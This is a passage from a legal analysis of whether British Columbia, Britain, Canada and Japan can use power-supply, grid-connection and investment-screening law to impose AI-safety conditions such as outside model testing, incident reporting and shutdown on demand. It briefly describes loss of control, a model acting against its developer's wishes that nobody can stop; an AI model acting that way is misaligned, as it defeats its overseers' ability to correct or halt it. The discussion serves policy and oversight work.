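In May 2024, three months after the first judge's ruling, British Columbia's legislature added section 21.1 to the Utilities Commission Act without waiting for the appeal. The section expressly allowed the cabinet to make regulations about electricity for cryptocurrency mining. On 28 June, the day the original pause ended, the cabinet used this power to stop BC Hydro from supplying certain mines, including Conifex's two sites, for another 18 months. Birnie (2026) reported for The Canadian Press that the province has since permanently banned new connections for cryptocurrency mining.

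In November 2025 the legislature replaced section 21.1 with a wider version in Bill 31, the *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2025). The new section still covers cryptocurrency, but also covers electricity used to make hydrogen for use outside Canada, or "to store or process electronic data, including electronic data used for artificial intelligence".

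For any of these uses, the cabinet may forbid a utility from supplying power, for a fixed period or indefinitely, so the first judge's doubt about a complete moratorium no longer matters. It may also cap the total supply and set the terms and conditions of service and the criteria a utility uses to choose its customers. It may make different rules for different people, facilities and activities. A utility must follow these regulations despite almost any other provision of the Act, including the rule against undue discrimination on which Conifex relied.

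### The 400 MW competition

The cabinet soon used the new power. On 30 January 2026 the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced a competition in which data centres would bid for up to 400 MW over two years. Mines, sawmills, factories and gas-export plants did not have to compete.

The cabinet set the limits in the *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (Government of British Columbia, 2026). AI data centres can have a total of 300 MW and conventional ones 100 MW, and anything the conventional ones do not take goes to AI. A site counts as an AI data centre if at least 10 per cent of its electricity goes to AI work, whether that is training a frontier model or running a customer-service chatbot. No single request can exceed 145 MW, so the company in the 300 MW example would have to cut its plans by about half to enter, and each of Conifex's sites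 would have been 5 MW too big.

BC Hydro (2026) runs the competition. Applicants must accept a price at least 10 per cent above the normal rate, show that they can afford the project, and agree to cut their demand by at least a tenth at a day's notice. BC Hydro then scores each project, with 30 per cent of the score based on its costs and benefits to BC Hydro, 20 per cent on its economic benefits to the province and local communities, and 10 per cent each on its environmental effects and its effects on First Nations.

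The remaining 30 per cent is for data sovereignty, which broadly means keeping data under Canadian control. BC Hydro considers where the applicant was formed, the extent of foreign control or access, and how much of the site the applicant will set aside for "digital sovereignty". A company headquartered abroad, like the one in the example, would start at a disadvantage.

According to BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections*, applicants were due to learn the result in mid-September 2026, although the date could change. BC Hydro does not appear to have publicly announced any winners by early December.

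Under the competition rules, BC Hydro makes every decision in its "sole, absolute and unfettered discretion", with no requirement to act reasonably. The official in Padfield claimed much the same discretion for his minister. But the rules also provide that the legislation prevails if the two conflict, and the regulation limits BC Hydro to a fixed list of factors when it assesses a project.

BC Hydro may already be close to going beyond the factors listed in the regulation. On data sovereignty, the regulation mentions where the applicant was incorporated and how it will safeguard data against disclosure outside Canada. Foreign control is not quite the same as either. A foreign company that bid through a Canadian subsidiary and lost marks for its ownership could argue that BC Hydro had considered a factor outside the list. BC Hydro would presumably answer that ownership affects how safe the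 data is, because a foreign parent might have to hand the data to its own government.

AI safety is much less closely related to the items on the list. BC Hydro could not award marks for external testing or incident reporting under the present regulation, even if it thought them sensible.

### Whether the cabinet could add an AI-safety criterion

The cabinet could amend the regulation without going back to the legislature. Whether the amendment was lawful would depend on the purpose of section 21.1. The section does not state its purpose, and the explanatory note to the bill in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia only describes what the section adds.

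The wording of section 21.1 favours the government. In Spath Holme, the rent cap survived largely because it was exactly the kind of order the statute described, and section 21.1 expressly provides for criteria for choosing who gets electricity for data processing. The government could also point to the data-sovereignty criterion. A rule about where a company is incorporated has no more to do with electricity than outside testing does, and if the cabinet may favour data centres that protect Canadian data, it is not obvious why it could not also favour those that let experts check their models. However, nobody appears to have tested the data-sovereignty criterion in court, so it shows only how the government reads the section, and that reading may be wrong.

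A company would reply that the three kinds of customer in section 21.1 (cryptocurrency mines, data centres and hydrogen exporters) all want a great deal of electricity but do not pose a similar danger to the public. BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026) explains that the government regarded them as providing fewer jobs and less revenue than natural-resource projects. The ministry gives similar reasons in its *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (Government of British Columbia, 2026), and describes the competition as a way to pace fast-growing industries. Section 21.1 is also part of an Act about utilities, and a regulation has to fit the purpose of the whole Act. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature had given the cabinet a power to ration electricity, but not to regulate AI.

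Even then, the government might be able to give AI safety a small role. If applicants together want more than 400 MW, BC Hydro has to reject some of them, and it already chooses partly on which projects are best for the province. A few marks for outside testing would fit fairly naturally into that assessment and would probably survive a legal challenge. The cabinet would take a much greater risk if it denied electricity to every frontier developer that would not promise to shut down a model when ordered to. That risk would be greatest when BC Hydro had power to spare, because the government could no longer say it was rationing electricity.

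A selection criterion would also have little effect after the competition was over. A company could promise outside testing, win its 145 MW and stop cooperating once it was connected. The cabinet could try to prevent this by making the promise a continuing condition of service. But BC Hydro would then have to judge whether experts had tested a model properly, and its main sanction would be to turn off the power. The condition would also help the company argue that the province was really regulating AI models used across the country, which may be outside its constitutional authority.

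The company may also have other ways to get power. Section 21.1 covers only electricity from a public utility, and BLG points out that a developer may be able to generate its own on site, for example from natural gas. A company that disliked British Columbia's terms could also look to neighbouring Alberta, where the grid operator has allowed a single project 970 MW. But the operator has now allocated all of its 1,200 MW interim limit, so the company might have to wait there too.

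### Consumers and connections in Great Britain

British ministers have no power like section 21.1, and they do not control a utility like BC Hydro. Private companies own most of the network. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a publicly owned but independent body, manages connections to the high-voltage grid. Ofgem, the energy regulator, supervises them. (Northern Ireland has its own system.)

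The Electricity Act 1989 is unusual among British statutes in stating its main purpose. When Ofgem or the Secretary of State carries out most functions under the Act, the principal objective is to protect the interests of existing and future consumers in relation to electricity carried by the networks. This objective doesn't extend to consumers' interests unrelated to electricity. A government lawyer could argue that protecting the public from a dangerous model protects consumers, since nearly everyone in Britain uses electricity, but an AI system that steals someone's medical records harms them as a patient rather than as an electricity consumer.

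Parliament has specified some consumer interests besides the size of their bills, including the security of the electricity supply and, since 2010, the reduction of greenhouse gases. In 2023 it amended the Act again to refer to the national net zero target. Parliament chose to mention climate change even though its connection with electricity was already strong, since power stations were among the largest sources of carbon dioxide. AI safety has a much weaker connection with electricity and Parliament has not mentioned it, so a court would be slow to find it in the same objective.

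Ofgem and the minister must also seek to protect the public from dangers arising from the generation, transmission, distribution or supply of electricity. A court would almost certainly limit this duty to dangers from the electricity system itself, such as shocks, fires and fallen cables. A very literal reading might extend the duty to AI models trained with grid electricity, but it would also extend it to crimes committed with power tools.

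A electricity distributor, which runs the local wires, must connect premises when the owner asks. It may refuse if something beyond its control prevents the connection, if connecting might breach safety rules, or if requiring it to connect would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. A 300 MW data centre would more likely connect to the high-voltage grid, where NESO's licence requires it to offer terms to applicants and not to discriminate between them.

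Connection dates and prices can still differ between customers. A site that needs a new substation, for example, may have to wait longer and pay more. But a company that was refused because it would not accept AI testing could make much the same argument as the rendering plant in Cornwall. A distributor might reply that it would be unreasonable to connect a reckless AI developer, but a British court would probably say that the exception for unreasonable connections concerns problems with making the connection, not what the customer's computers produce.

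Ministers also have less control over Ofgem than British Columbia's cabinet has over the commission. They can publish a statement of the government's priorities for energy policy, which Ofgem must take into account, but Ofgem's principal objective still comes first. They cannot simply order Ofgem to use any of its powers, as the cabinet can order the commission under section 3. A minister who tried to direct Ofgem through guidance on AI would face Lord Carnwath's objection in the pensions case, that the minister was making a choice the law had given to someone else.

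### The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025

Britain used to deal with grid connection requests mainly in the order they arrived, and speculative projects clogged the queue. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 supports a move away from that system. For a limited period, it lets the Secretary of State and Ofgem change licences, industry rules and connection agreements to improve how the queue works. It also provides for network operators to consider strategic energy plans when they manage connections, so that projects the country needs more can go first.

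The Act is the most promising of the British provisions for a government that wants to favour some data centres over others. Ministers could probably use it to speed up data centres in places with spare grid capacity, or those that agree to reduce their demand when electricity is short. They could also argue that a strategic plan may identify which data centres the country needs, and that it has a greater need for those whose owners accept AI testing. But Parliament gave these powers to improve the management of connections. Unlike section 21.1, they do not mention AI, and they do not provide for general conditions on supplying a particular industry. Outside testing of AI would not help anyone manage the queue or plan the energy system, so a court would probably reject an AI-safety criterion under this Act.

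This would be a problem for ministers who wanted to add an AI-safety test to the Data Centre Covenant, because the Covenant's main reward is a quicker grid connection. If one data centre moves up the queue because its owner signed AI-safety commitments, another project may have to wait longer, whereas a subsidy to one company does not necessarily take anything from another. The developer of the delayed project could ask what those commitments have to do with the grid.

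Ministers can use section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 to deal with an AI system that threatens the electricity supply. It lets the Secretary of State give network companies directions to protect electricity installations or to mitigate an emergency that may disrupt supplies. If she had good evidence that a model in the 300 MW data centre was attacking the grid's control systems, she could probably order the network company to disconnect the site. She could not use section 96 to demand incident reports from a developer whose model endangered only hospitals or banks.

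## Investment screening used to impose AI-safety conditions

Investment-screening law lets a government attach conditions to an investment or takeover to protect national security, and these conditions can govern how a company behaves for years afterwards. Screening is a better route to AI-safety commitments than planning or electricity law because some of the dangers people fear from frontier models are plainly matters of national security. But screening laws are about investments, and many of these dangers would exist whoever owned the company.

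### What the British Act covers

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* applies when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, which the Act calls a "trigger event". One example is a shareholder's stake rising from less than 75 per cent of a company to 75 per cent or more. Assets include land, source code and algorithms (Scott 2026, *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021*). The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

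A UK minister, currently the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, can call in an acquisition for review if the minister reasonably suspects that it may put national security at risk. In seventeen sensitive fields, including AI, buyers of companies must notify the government first, and a deal they complete without approval is void. Scott reports that officials reviewed more than 1,000 acquisitions in the year to March 2025. Only 17 ended in a final order, which blocks a deal, unwinds it or sets conditions.

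The company in the 300 MW example might escape review. If it builds on land it has owned for years, nobody gains control of a business or asset. If it buys a site, the minister could call in the purchase as an asset acquisition, but the government said in 2021 that it would generally be interested in land only if the land was a sensitive site or close to one. The Act would apply much more clearly if the company bought a British AI laboratory or an existing data-centre business.

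Under section 26, the minister may make a final order only if satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a trigger event and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it. The minister must also reasonably consider the terms of the order "necessary and proportionate for the purpose of preventing, remedying or mitigating the risk".

An order that passes this test can require a person "to do, or not to do, particular things", and can appoint somebody to supervise. When an Indian conglomerate bought a large stake in BT, the telecoms company, the order required BT to set up a committee to oversee its national-security work. Other orders have required companies to keep certain operations in the UK or to warn the government before starting certain activities. An order can also govern what a company does abroad if it is a UK company or carries on business in the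 UK. An order could therefore apply to a model that a company trains in Britain and runs from servers elsewhere. Breaking an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The Act does not define national security, because the government wanted room to respond to new threats. In Rehman, a deportation case from 2001, Lord Hoffmann said the phrase meant "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". He thought its meaning was a question of law, but that it was for ministers to decide whether something was in the interests of national security, because that was a matter of judgment and policy.

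### LetterOne and the broadband company

In January 2021 the investment group LetterOne paid £100 for FibreMe, a company that was not yet operating. Six weeks earlier, an official had told the group that she "could not imagine" ministers calling in the purchase for review. LetterOne renamed the company Upp and invested £143.7 million in a broadband network in the east of England. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain imposed sanctions on several of the Russian businessmen who ultimately owned LetterOne.

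In December 2022 the business secretary ordered LetterOne to sell Upp. Officials feared that the Russian state could use pressure on the owners to access customers' data, disrupt the network or influence the company's decisions. LetterOne had offered to limit its involvement in Upp instead. Officials developed this offer into a package under which LetterOne's staff would lose access to sensitive sites and data, the government would approve every director, and an outside auditor would check compliance twice a year. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that the package would not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in September 2023 for less than LetterOne had invested.

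LetterOne's challenge was the first under the Act to reach judgment. It argued that a forced sale was disproportionate and irrational, that the minister had considered the wrong matters, that the process was unfair and that it should have received compensation. In the High Court in 2024, Mrs Justice Farbey rejected all of these arguments on the open evidence and said that the closed evidence, which LetterOne could not see, supported her conclusions. She took it as axiomatic that Parliament had entrusted the assessment of national-security risks to ministers, not judges, and wrote that "the scope for the intervention of unelected judges is limited". The business secretary had made the decision personally and did not have to wait until Russia applied pressure.

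LetterOne appealed only on compensation and lost again in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (Court of Appeal, 2025). Lord Justice Singh said that Parliament and ministers had a wide margin of judgment over compensation as well as over the decision to interfere with the property. On 23 March 2026, the Supreme Court gave permission for a further appeal, according to its *Permission to Appeal* (UK Supreme Court, 2026) list. The issue is whether the state may take someone's property in the public interest without making sure they recover its market value. If LetterOne wins, it may get some money, but the order will stand.

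Improper purpose was never in issue. LetterOne accepted that its purchase was a trigger event, that a risk to national security had arisen from it and that some order was justified. It disputed only how far the order should go.

LetterOne came closest to an improper-purpose argument when it complained about diplomacy. Officials had told the minister that a forced sale carried a lower diplomatic risk than the milder package, and that allies might think Britain "too soft". LetterOne said these points were irrelevant. Farbey did not say whether they were, but she found that, on a fair reading of the documents, the minister had not made the order for reasons other than national security. He had been given the legal test in writing and had marked it in the margin. Her finding suggests that a court would take the argument seriously if the documents showed that a minister had acted for another reason.

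LetterOne also argued that the minister should have considered gentler powers in other Acts. One of these, in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets a minister order a telecoms operator to take steps that are necessary "in the interests of national security". The literal wording could have covered Upp, but Farbey read it in its context, the regulation of investigatory powers, and held that it had nothing to do with the risks of owning a broadband network. The government won the point, but AI companies could use the same method of interpretation against a minister who treated the 2021 Act as a general power over dangerous technology.

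Ministers also won the second challenge. In 2024 the government ordered a buyer backed by Chinese state funds to sell its shares in FTDI, a Glasgow company that designs chips for USB connections. Scott notes that the judges called the relevant parts of the order "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". They still upheld the order because other documents showed the minister's reasons.

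### Canada and the TikTok undertakings

Canada's law would cover the 300 MW data centre more easily than Britain's would. The Investment Canada Act applies only to non-Canadians, but it lets the government review new businesses as well as takeovers, whatever their value. The *Guidelines on the National Security Review of Investments* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2021), revised in 2025, explain that the industry minister can clear an investment that would not injure national security, either as proposed or because of undertakings the investor has given. Otherwise the minister refers it to the cabinet.

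Under section 25.4 of the *Investment Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 2024), the cabinet may then take any measures on the investment that it "considers advisable to protect national security", including allowing the investment on conditions. "Advisable" is looser than "necessary and proportionate", but the purpose is still limited to national security, and a court would expect the cabinet to have interpreted that limit reasonably.

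The guidelines list factors such as the transfer of sensitive technology, the security of critical infrastructure, espionage, and help for terrorists or organised crime. In March 2025 the government added economic security to the list (*Updated Guidelines on the National Security Review of Investments*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025). A minister could add frontier AI in the same way, without going to Parliament. But guidelines only show how the government reads the Act, so they cannot make something a matter of national security if the Act does not.

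A Canadian court nearly had to consider improper purpose under this Act. In November 2024 the government ordered TikTok's Canadian company to wind up its business, though Canadians could still use the app. The government cited "specific national security risks" connected with TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, but did not describe them. TikTok asked the Federal Court to set the order aside as unreasonable, "grossly disproportionate" and "driven by improper purposes", according to BetaKit's *TikTok challenges feds' shutdown order*. It also complained that the review had ended abruptly after TikTok failed to answer a form letter inviting further security undertakings. TikTok said officials had led it to believe no answer was needed.

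On 21 January 2026 the court set the order aside and sent the matter back for a new review. The government had itself asked for this ruling (meadowlakeNOW, 2026) under a settlement with TikTok, although some early reports presented it as a defeat for the government. Geist (2026) points out in *Canadian TikTok Ban Called Off* that the court did not examine the substance of the case. The allegation of improper purpose therefore remains untested.

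The new review ended on 9 March, when the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, allowed the business to continue subject to legally binding undertakings. According to *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (Government of Canada, 2026), TikTok will control access to Canadians' data through new security gateways, and an independent monitor will audit those controls. TikTok will also improve its protection of minors, keep a physical presence in Canada and invest in the country's cultural sector.

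The data terms fit the Investment Canada Act well, since the guidelines mention sensitive personal data that somebody could exploit to harm national security. The terms for minors are harder to explain, because it is not obvious how protecting children from a badly designed app protects national security, and the minister's statement did not try to connect the two. Jobs and culture are even less related to national security, although the Act has a separate procedure for judging whether some large investments are of net benefit to Canada.

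A government that wanted AI-safety commitments could cite TikTok as a precedent, though a weak one, for adding other public goods to a security review. TikTok accepted the terms to stay in business and had good reason not to challenge them, so its agreement doesn't show that the Act allows them.

### Japan's 2026 reform

Japan screens foreign investment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the law at issue in the COCOM case of 1969. Foreign investors in designated industries must notify the government in advance. Ministers can recommend changes, and then order them, if an investment is likely to harm national security, public order or public safety, or seriously damage the Japanese economy. These grounds are much wider than the British or Canadian test. In 2008 the government relied on public order to stop a British hedge fund from raising its stake in J-Power, an electricity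 company, to 20 per cent, because it feared the purchase would threaten the stability of the power supply and Japan's nuclear policy. The fund did not challenge the decision in court.

The Diet passed a major reform of the screening rules on 29 May 2026, according to Orrick's *Japan Passes Major Reform of Foreign Investment Screening Regime Under FEFTA* (2026). In the change most relevant to AI, the new Act clarifies when and how officials use "risk mitigation measures", or conditions on investment, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the authorities could already require such measures in practice. An investor who made promises about its models would now do so under a statutory procedure, a firmer basis than administrative guidance.

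The reform also covers some indirect acquisitions, such as buying at least half the votes in a foreign company that holds shares in a Japanese one. The authorities will be able to demand reports from investors who did not have to notify them in advance, and to recommend or order a sale if a security concern emerges later. This could matter if an investor buys a data centre and later decides to train frontier models there.

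A new screening committee brings other ministries into the process. Under the plan that the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) described in May, the Finance Ministry and the National Security Secretariat chair it jointly. This change was already in force by mid-June, according to Asaoka, Shimada and colleagues (2026) in *"J-CFIUS" reforms are here*, while most of the other changes will take effect within a year. Cabinet Orders will set out much of the detail, as Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime* (2026) explains. None of the official aims mentions AI safety. The Finance Ministry says the purpose is to encourage investment that helps the economy while dealing with investment that may threaten national security.

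### Which AI dangers are matters of national security

Theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, is the easiest case. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and a hostile state that obtained those of a frontier model would gain a sensitive technology. The government had a similar worry in the FTDI case. Silicon UK's *UK Rejects Chinese Plea Over Divest Order For Scottish Chip Firm* reports that it was concerned about chip designs going to China. Conditions on who may enter the building, who may handle the weights and how quickly the company must report an attempted theft would look quite ordinary in a final order.

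The link to national security is almost as clear when a model could help people make weapons. No judge is likely to say that a model has nothing to do with national security if it could guide a terrorist group through making a nerve agent or break into the control systems of power stations. The UK government made a similar distinction in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

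Loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, is less certain to count as a national security risk. Screening laws are mostly aimed at threats from people. In LetterOne the government's lawyer described the Act as a way to prevent "hostile actors" from gaining control of critical parts of the economy, and a company could argue that a model which goes wrong by accident is not a hostile actor. But section 26 doesn't mention hostile actors, and British governments have long treated some accidents as security matters. The 2010 National Security Strategy put major accidents and natural hazards, such as pandemic flu, in its top tier of risks alongside terrorism. If the minister had good evidence that a model might disable hospitals or the electricity grid, a court would probably accept that the security of the country's people was at stake. The evidence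 is the weaker part of the argument, since experts disagree about how likely this is. That disagreement would matter less in a security case than in most others, because judges are reluctant to make their own predictions about future risk.

Consumer harm is hard to treat as a national-security risk. A chatbot that gives poor financial advice, or recruitment software that rejects good candidates because of their race, can seriously harm many people. But if any harm to enough of the population were a national-security risk, unsafe cars and misleading mortgages would qualify too, and the minister could use takeovers to regulate nearly every industry. Conditions requiring general good governance, such as publishing an ethics policy or appointing an independent director, are the hardest to justify on national-security grounds, unless they are a means of controlling one of the more serious dangers.

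Some commitments in the 300 MW example could belong to more than one of these groups. Incident reporting could cover a spy's attempt to copy the model's weights or a chatbot's rude replies to customers, so a minister would have to specify which incidents must be reported to the government.

### Whether the danger comes from the deal

Under section 26, the risk to national security must arise from the trigger event, so even a grave danger is not enough on its own. Suppose a foreign company buys a British laboratory whose model could already help terrorists design a virus. If the new owner would take the same precautions as the old one, it is hard to see what risk the takeover has created. The minister may well believe that every such laboratory needs outside testing, but that is a reason for legislation covering all of them. Lord Justice Singh's description of the Act in the Court of Appeal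 would help the company, because he treated it as a means of controlling who may own shares in a company when ministers think that national security is at risk.

The facts of LetterOne could support a decent reply from the government. FibreMe had no network when LetterOne bought it. The danger came from what the buyer later built and from the invasion of Ukraine, which began a year after the purchase, yet everyone agreed that the risk had arisen from the purchase. By the same reasoning, buying land for a data centre may give rise to a risk from the model the buyer later trains there.

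The parties in LetterOne did not dispute the point, so the judge did not have to decide how direct the connection must be. The danger from Upp also depended on who owned it and ended when Virgin Media O2 took over, whereas the danger from a frontier model may depend much less on its owner. If a minister imposed testing on the buyer of one site while a company next door trained a similar model on land it had owned for years, the minister would be using the Act to regulate AI but reaching only developers that had made an acquisition.

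A change of ownership sometimes does affect safety. The buyer may answer to a hostile government or have a history of releasing models without safeguards. It may plan to close the laboratory's safety team, or to move the weights to a country where British officials cannot inspect them. In each case the minister can compare the laboratory before and after the deal and identify what has become more dangerous.

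A Canadian minister would have less trouble justifying AI-safety conditions on a new data centre, because the test under the Investment Canada Act is whether the investment would injure national security, and the data centre is itself the investment. Under the guidelines, officials consider the business's activities as well as who is investing. But a Canadian-owned company could build an identical data centre without any review, so the foreign investor would question how its nationality was relevant to the danger.

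### What a condition on model testing would have to show

Suppose the British laboratory's present owner lets the AI Security Institute test each model before release, and the foreign buyer intends to end the testing. In its last tests, the institute found that the laboratory's best model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus, and the laboratory fixed the problem before release.

A final order could require the tests to continue. It would have a good chance of surviving a challenge, because the minister could name the danger, show that the takeover would make it worse, and point to evidence that testing reduces it. The order could also appoint the institute to carry out the tests, which would give it a legal right of access it otherwise lacks.

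The same order would be open to legal challenge if it also required tests for political bias or bad medical advice, since those have no connection with the virus. The power to block a takeover does not let a minister allow it on whatever terms the minister likes, because section 26 requires the terms of an order to be necessary and proportionate to the risk. The minister would also have to justify applying the tests to models that the buyer's parent company makes in other countries, and explain why a milder condition, such as a right to see the laboratory's own test results, would not be enough.

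A promise to shut down a model on demand would need similar limits. It would be easiest to defend if the screening order restricted shutdowns to emergencies that threatened national security and specified who could declare one. The company would point out that an unlimited right to switch off its main product would be useful for many purposes.

LetterOne shows that ministers may also doubt whether testing would work. The government there preferred a sale partly because officials would have had to keep checking the auditor's reports. Farbey thought it "naïve" to suppose that an outside auditor could do the job without using public resources. A minister might therefore block a deal even if the company was willing to accept testing, and would have a good chance of winning in court.

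Timing is another problem, because the minister may call in each trigger event only once. The minister keeps any order under review and can vary it, but if a takeover was cleared without conditions, the minister cannot reopen it on the ground that the company's next model is far more capable. Officials therefore have an incentive to write broad conditions at the start, when the risk they must identify is still vague.

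### Facts for the minister, words for the court

In all three countries, judges defer heavily to ministers on the facts of a security risk. The contrast with questions of law is especially sharp in Britain. A judge will rarely disagree with a minister's conclusion that a buyer would pass a model to a foreign army, but whether section 26 covers the harm at all is a question of law, which courts decide for themselves.

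Legal questions about the Act's scope can be hard to separate from factual questions about risk, because a minister will naturally present the first as the second. The minister might argue that unreliable chatbots weaken public trust, that weak public trust helps hostile states, and that chatbots are therefore a national-security risk. A judge could accept every factual step and still hold that the connection is too remote to fall within section 26.

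Recent government language encourages this sort of stretching. Scott quotes last year's National Security Strategy as saying that "economic security is national security", and says the government has since linked economic security to living standards in every part of the country. Ministers can use the words that broadly in a speech without amending the 2021 Act. However, Scott doubts that companies will get far by asking courts to read the Act narrowly to protect property, and both companies that have taken a final order to judgment have lost.

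Canadian courts review the government's reading of the statute for reasonableness, but they have still limited what counts as security. In Mason (2023), officials wanted to use the security provisions of immigration law against two foreign nationals accused of violence, one of whom had allegedly fired a gun during an argument in a bar. The provision referred to acts that might endanger people in Canada, which was broad enough to cover the shooting, but the Supreme Court held that the only reasonable reading required a link to national security or the security of Canada. A company could use that ruling to challenge a condition about ordinary consumer harm, but it would help much less against a condition about biological weapons.

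A Japanese company would find it harder to argue from the wording, because "public order" and "public safety" could cover many AI dangers that "national security" does not. The COCOM ruling would help it little, since the court there objected that the Act's aims were economic, and the screening rules now name security expressly. It would do better to argue that the screening power concerns what a foreign investor might do, and that the ministry's only objection to the investor was its refusal to accept a rule that no Japanese company had to follow.

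## Who can sue, what a court can order and why misuse may go unchallenged

If a minister unlawfully uses a planning or investment power to obtain AI-safety commitments, the decision still stands unless someone with the right to challenge it does so in time. Even if the challenge succeeds, the court may leave the decision in place or let the minister make it again.

### Operators, rivals and neighbours

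A person has standing if the courts will let them bring a claim. In all three countries, an operator has standing to challenge a refusal or a condition that applies to it. The rules for everyone else differ much more between the countries.

English courts are fairly generous about who can sue. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" and the court's permission, which requires an arguable case. Neighbours usually have a sufficient interest, and so do many campaign groups, such as the World Development Movement in the Pergau Dam case. A business may also challenge planning permission that somebody else holds. Counsel's *Thornton Hall Hotel Ltd and another v Thornton Holdings Ltd* reports a case in which a hotel company persuaded the court to quash permission for three marquees on another firm's land.

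In Canada's federal courts, a claimant must be "directly affected" by the decision, and a company that merely faces more competition often is not. A campaign group can ask for public-interest standing instead. The court then considers whether the issue is serious, whether the group has a genuine interest in it, and whether the claim is a reasonable and effective way to bring the issue to court.

Japan has stricter rules on who can sue. A claimant needs a "legal interest", which means the statute behind the decision must protect the claimant's own interests as well as the public's. In 1962 the Supreme Court let existing bathhouse owners challenge a competitor's licence, because the rules on spacing bathhouses were partly meant to protect them. In 2005 it let residents who faced serious noise and vibration challenge a plan to elevate a Tokyo railway. But in 1989 it turned away scholars who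 studied an ancient site in Hamamatsu and wanted to keep its protected status. A group worried about AI would probably be turned away too.

Few of these outsiders would object to the commitments themselves. People living beside the 300 MW site may hate the pylons and generators but are unlikely to mind model testing, although they could use an improper purpose as a ground for stopping the building. Groups that campaign on AI risk would probably welcome the commitments. A developer that lost its place in the grid queue to a company that signed the commitments may have the best reason to sue.

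### Deadlines

The periods below are most likely to matter in the 300 MW example. The English periods come from the Ministry of Justice's court rules and the relevant Acts, including the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*.

| Decision | Time to bring a claim | Can the court extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most public decisions in England, including most on electricity | Promptly, and within three months | Yes, for a good reason |
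| Council's grant of planning permission in England | Six weeks | Yes, but rarely |
| Minister's or inspector's decision on a planning appeal in England | Six weeks | Not for filing the claim |
| Development consent order for a nationally significant project | Six weeks | No |
| Final order on national security in the UK | 28 days | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| Canadian federal decision, including investment screening | 30 days after the claimant is told | Yes |
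| Canadian provincial decision | 30 days in Ontario, six months in Alberta, no general limit in British Columbia | Yes in Ontario, no in Alberta |
| Japanese administrative decision | Six months after the claimant learns of it, and one year after its date | Yes, for a legitimate reason |

When a council refuses an English operator's application, the operator normally appeals to the minister first, and has six months to do so. If it loses the appeal, the six weeks in the table begin. The claimant must both file the claim with the court and serve it on the defendant in that time, as Local Government Lawyer's *Much ado about timescales* explains. Ricketts's *Keeping up* describes a claim by Arun's council against an inspector's decision. The council emailed its papers to the developer's planning consultant, who had not confirmed that he could accept them. It served them correctly 32 days late,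 and the judge dismissed the claim in May 2026. The marquee case was a rare exception to the deadline. The hotel company sued more than five and a half years after the permission, but the council had mistakenly left out the conditions that would have made the permission temporary, according to Landmark Chambers (2018).

Short deadlines are a particular problem in improper-purpose cases because the evidence tends to emerge late. British officials have 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, which is about as long as a company has to challenge a final order. According to the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, the minister made the order on 5 November 2024, and the owner of FTDI, the Glasgow chip designer, filed its claim on 3 December, the twenty-eighth and last day allowed. A court might treat the late discovery of a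 hidden motive as an exceptional circumstance and allow a late claim, but a company could not count on it.

Ministers want objections to nationally significant projects to come earlier still. Under a proposal in the UK Government's *Getting Britain Building* (2026), a minister could publish a draft decision and open a fixed period for challenges. Courts would refuse to hear any point that nobody had raised before the period ended. A neighbour who learned of the real motive for the decision from a leak after that might be too late to raise it. The proposal, published in May, needed legislation.

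### A half-built data centre in England

Suppose a council grants permission for the 300 MW site because the operator has promised to let outsiders test its models. A neighbour sues, and the operator starts building anyway. Challenges to nationally significant projects have taken about 16 months on average, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026), and at that pace the data centre could be half built when the judge rules. (A cautious operator could wait. Jones Day (2026) explains that since February a developer facing such a challenge gets an extra year to start work, and longer if the case goes to appeal.)

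If the neighbour wins, the usual remedy is a quashing order, which cancels the permission as if the council had never granted it. The operator would then own a half-finished building with no planning permission. The council could grant a new permission without relying on the testing promise, but the judge could not grant one in the council's place, because an English court can substitute its own decision only for that of another court or a tribunal (Kohli and Calzavara, *Remedies in Judicial Review*, 2026).

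The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 gave judges two milder options, now in section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*. One is a suspended quashing order, which takes effect on a later date, so the operator could keep building while the council reconsidered. But once the order takes effect, it normally invalidates the permission from the date it was granted. Work done in the meantime would then lack planning permission unless the council had granted a new one.

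A prospective quashing order removes or limits that backward effect, so the finished half of the data centre could remain lawful and the operator would need permission only for the rest. The judge has to consider the interests of people who relied on the decision. That would help an operator with a thousand builders on site, though less if it had started work knowing about the claim.

Judges have rarely used these powers outside criminal cases. Kohli and Calzavara know of one civil example. In 2023, a judge suspended an order for three weeks so that Kent County Council and the Home Office could replace an unlawful arrangement for unaccompanied child asylum seekers.

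A court may also find a decision unlawful, including for an improper purpose, and order nothing. It must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the claimant would have ended up in much the same position without the error, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant one. *Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) cites a 2025 case about the ban on XL Bully dogs, in which the Court of Appeal saw no reason why this rule could not apply even to regulations outside the powers in an Act.

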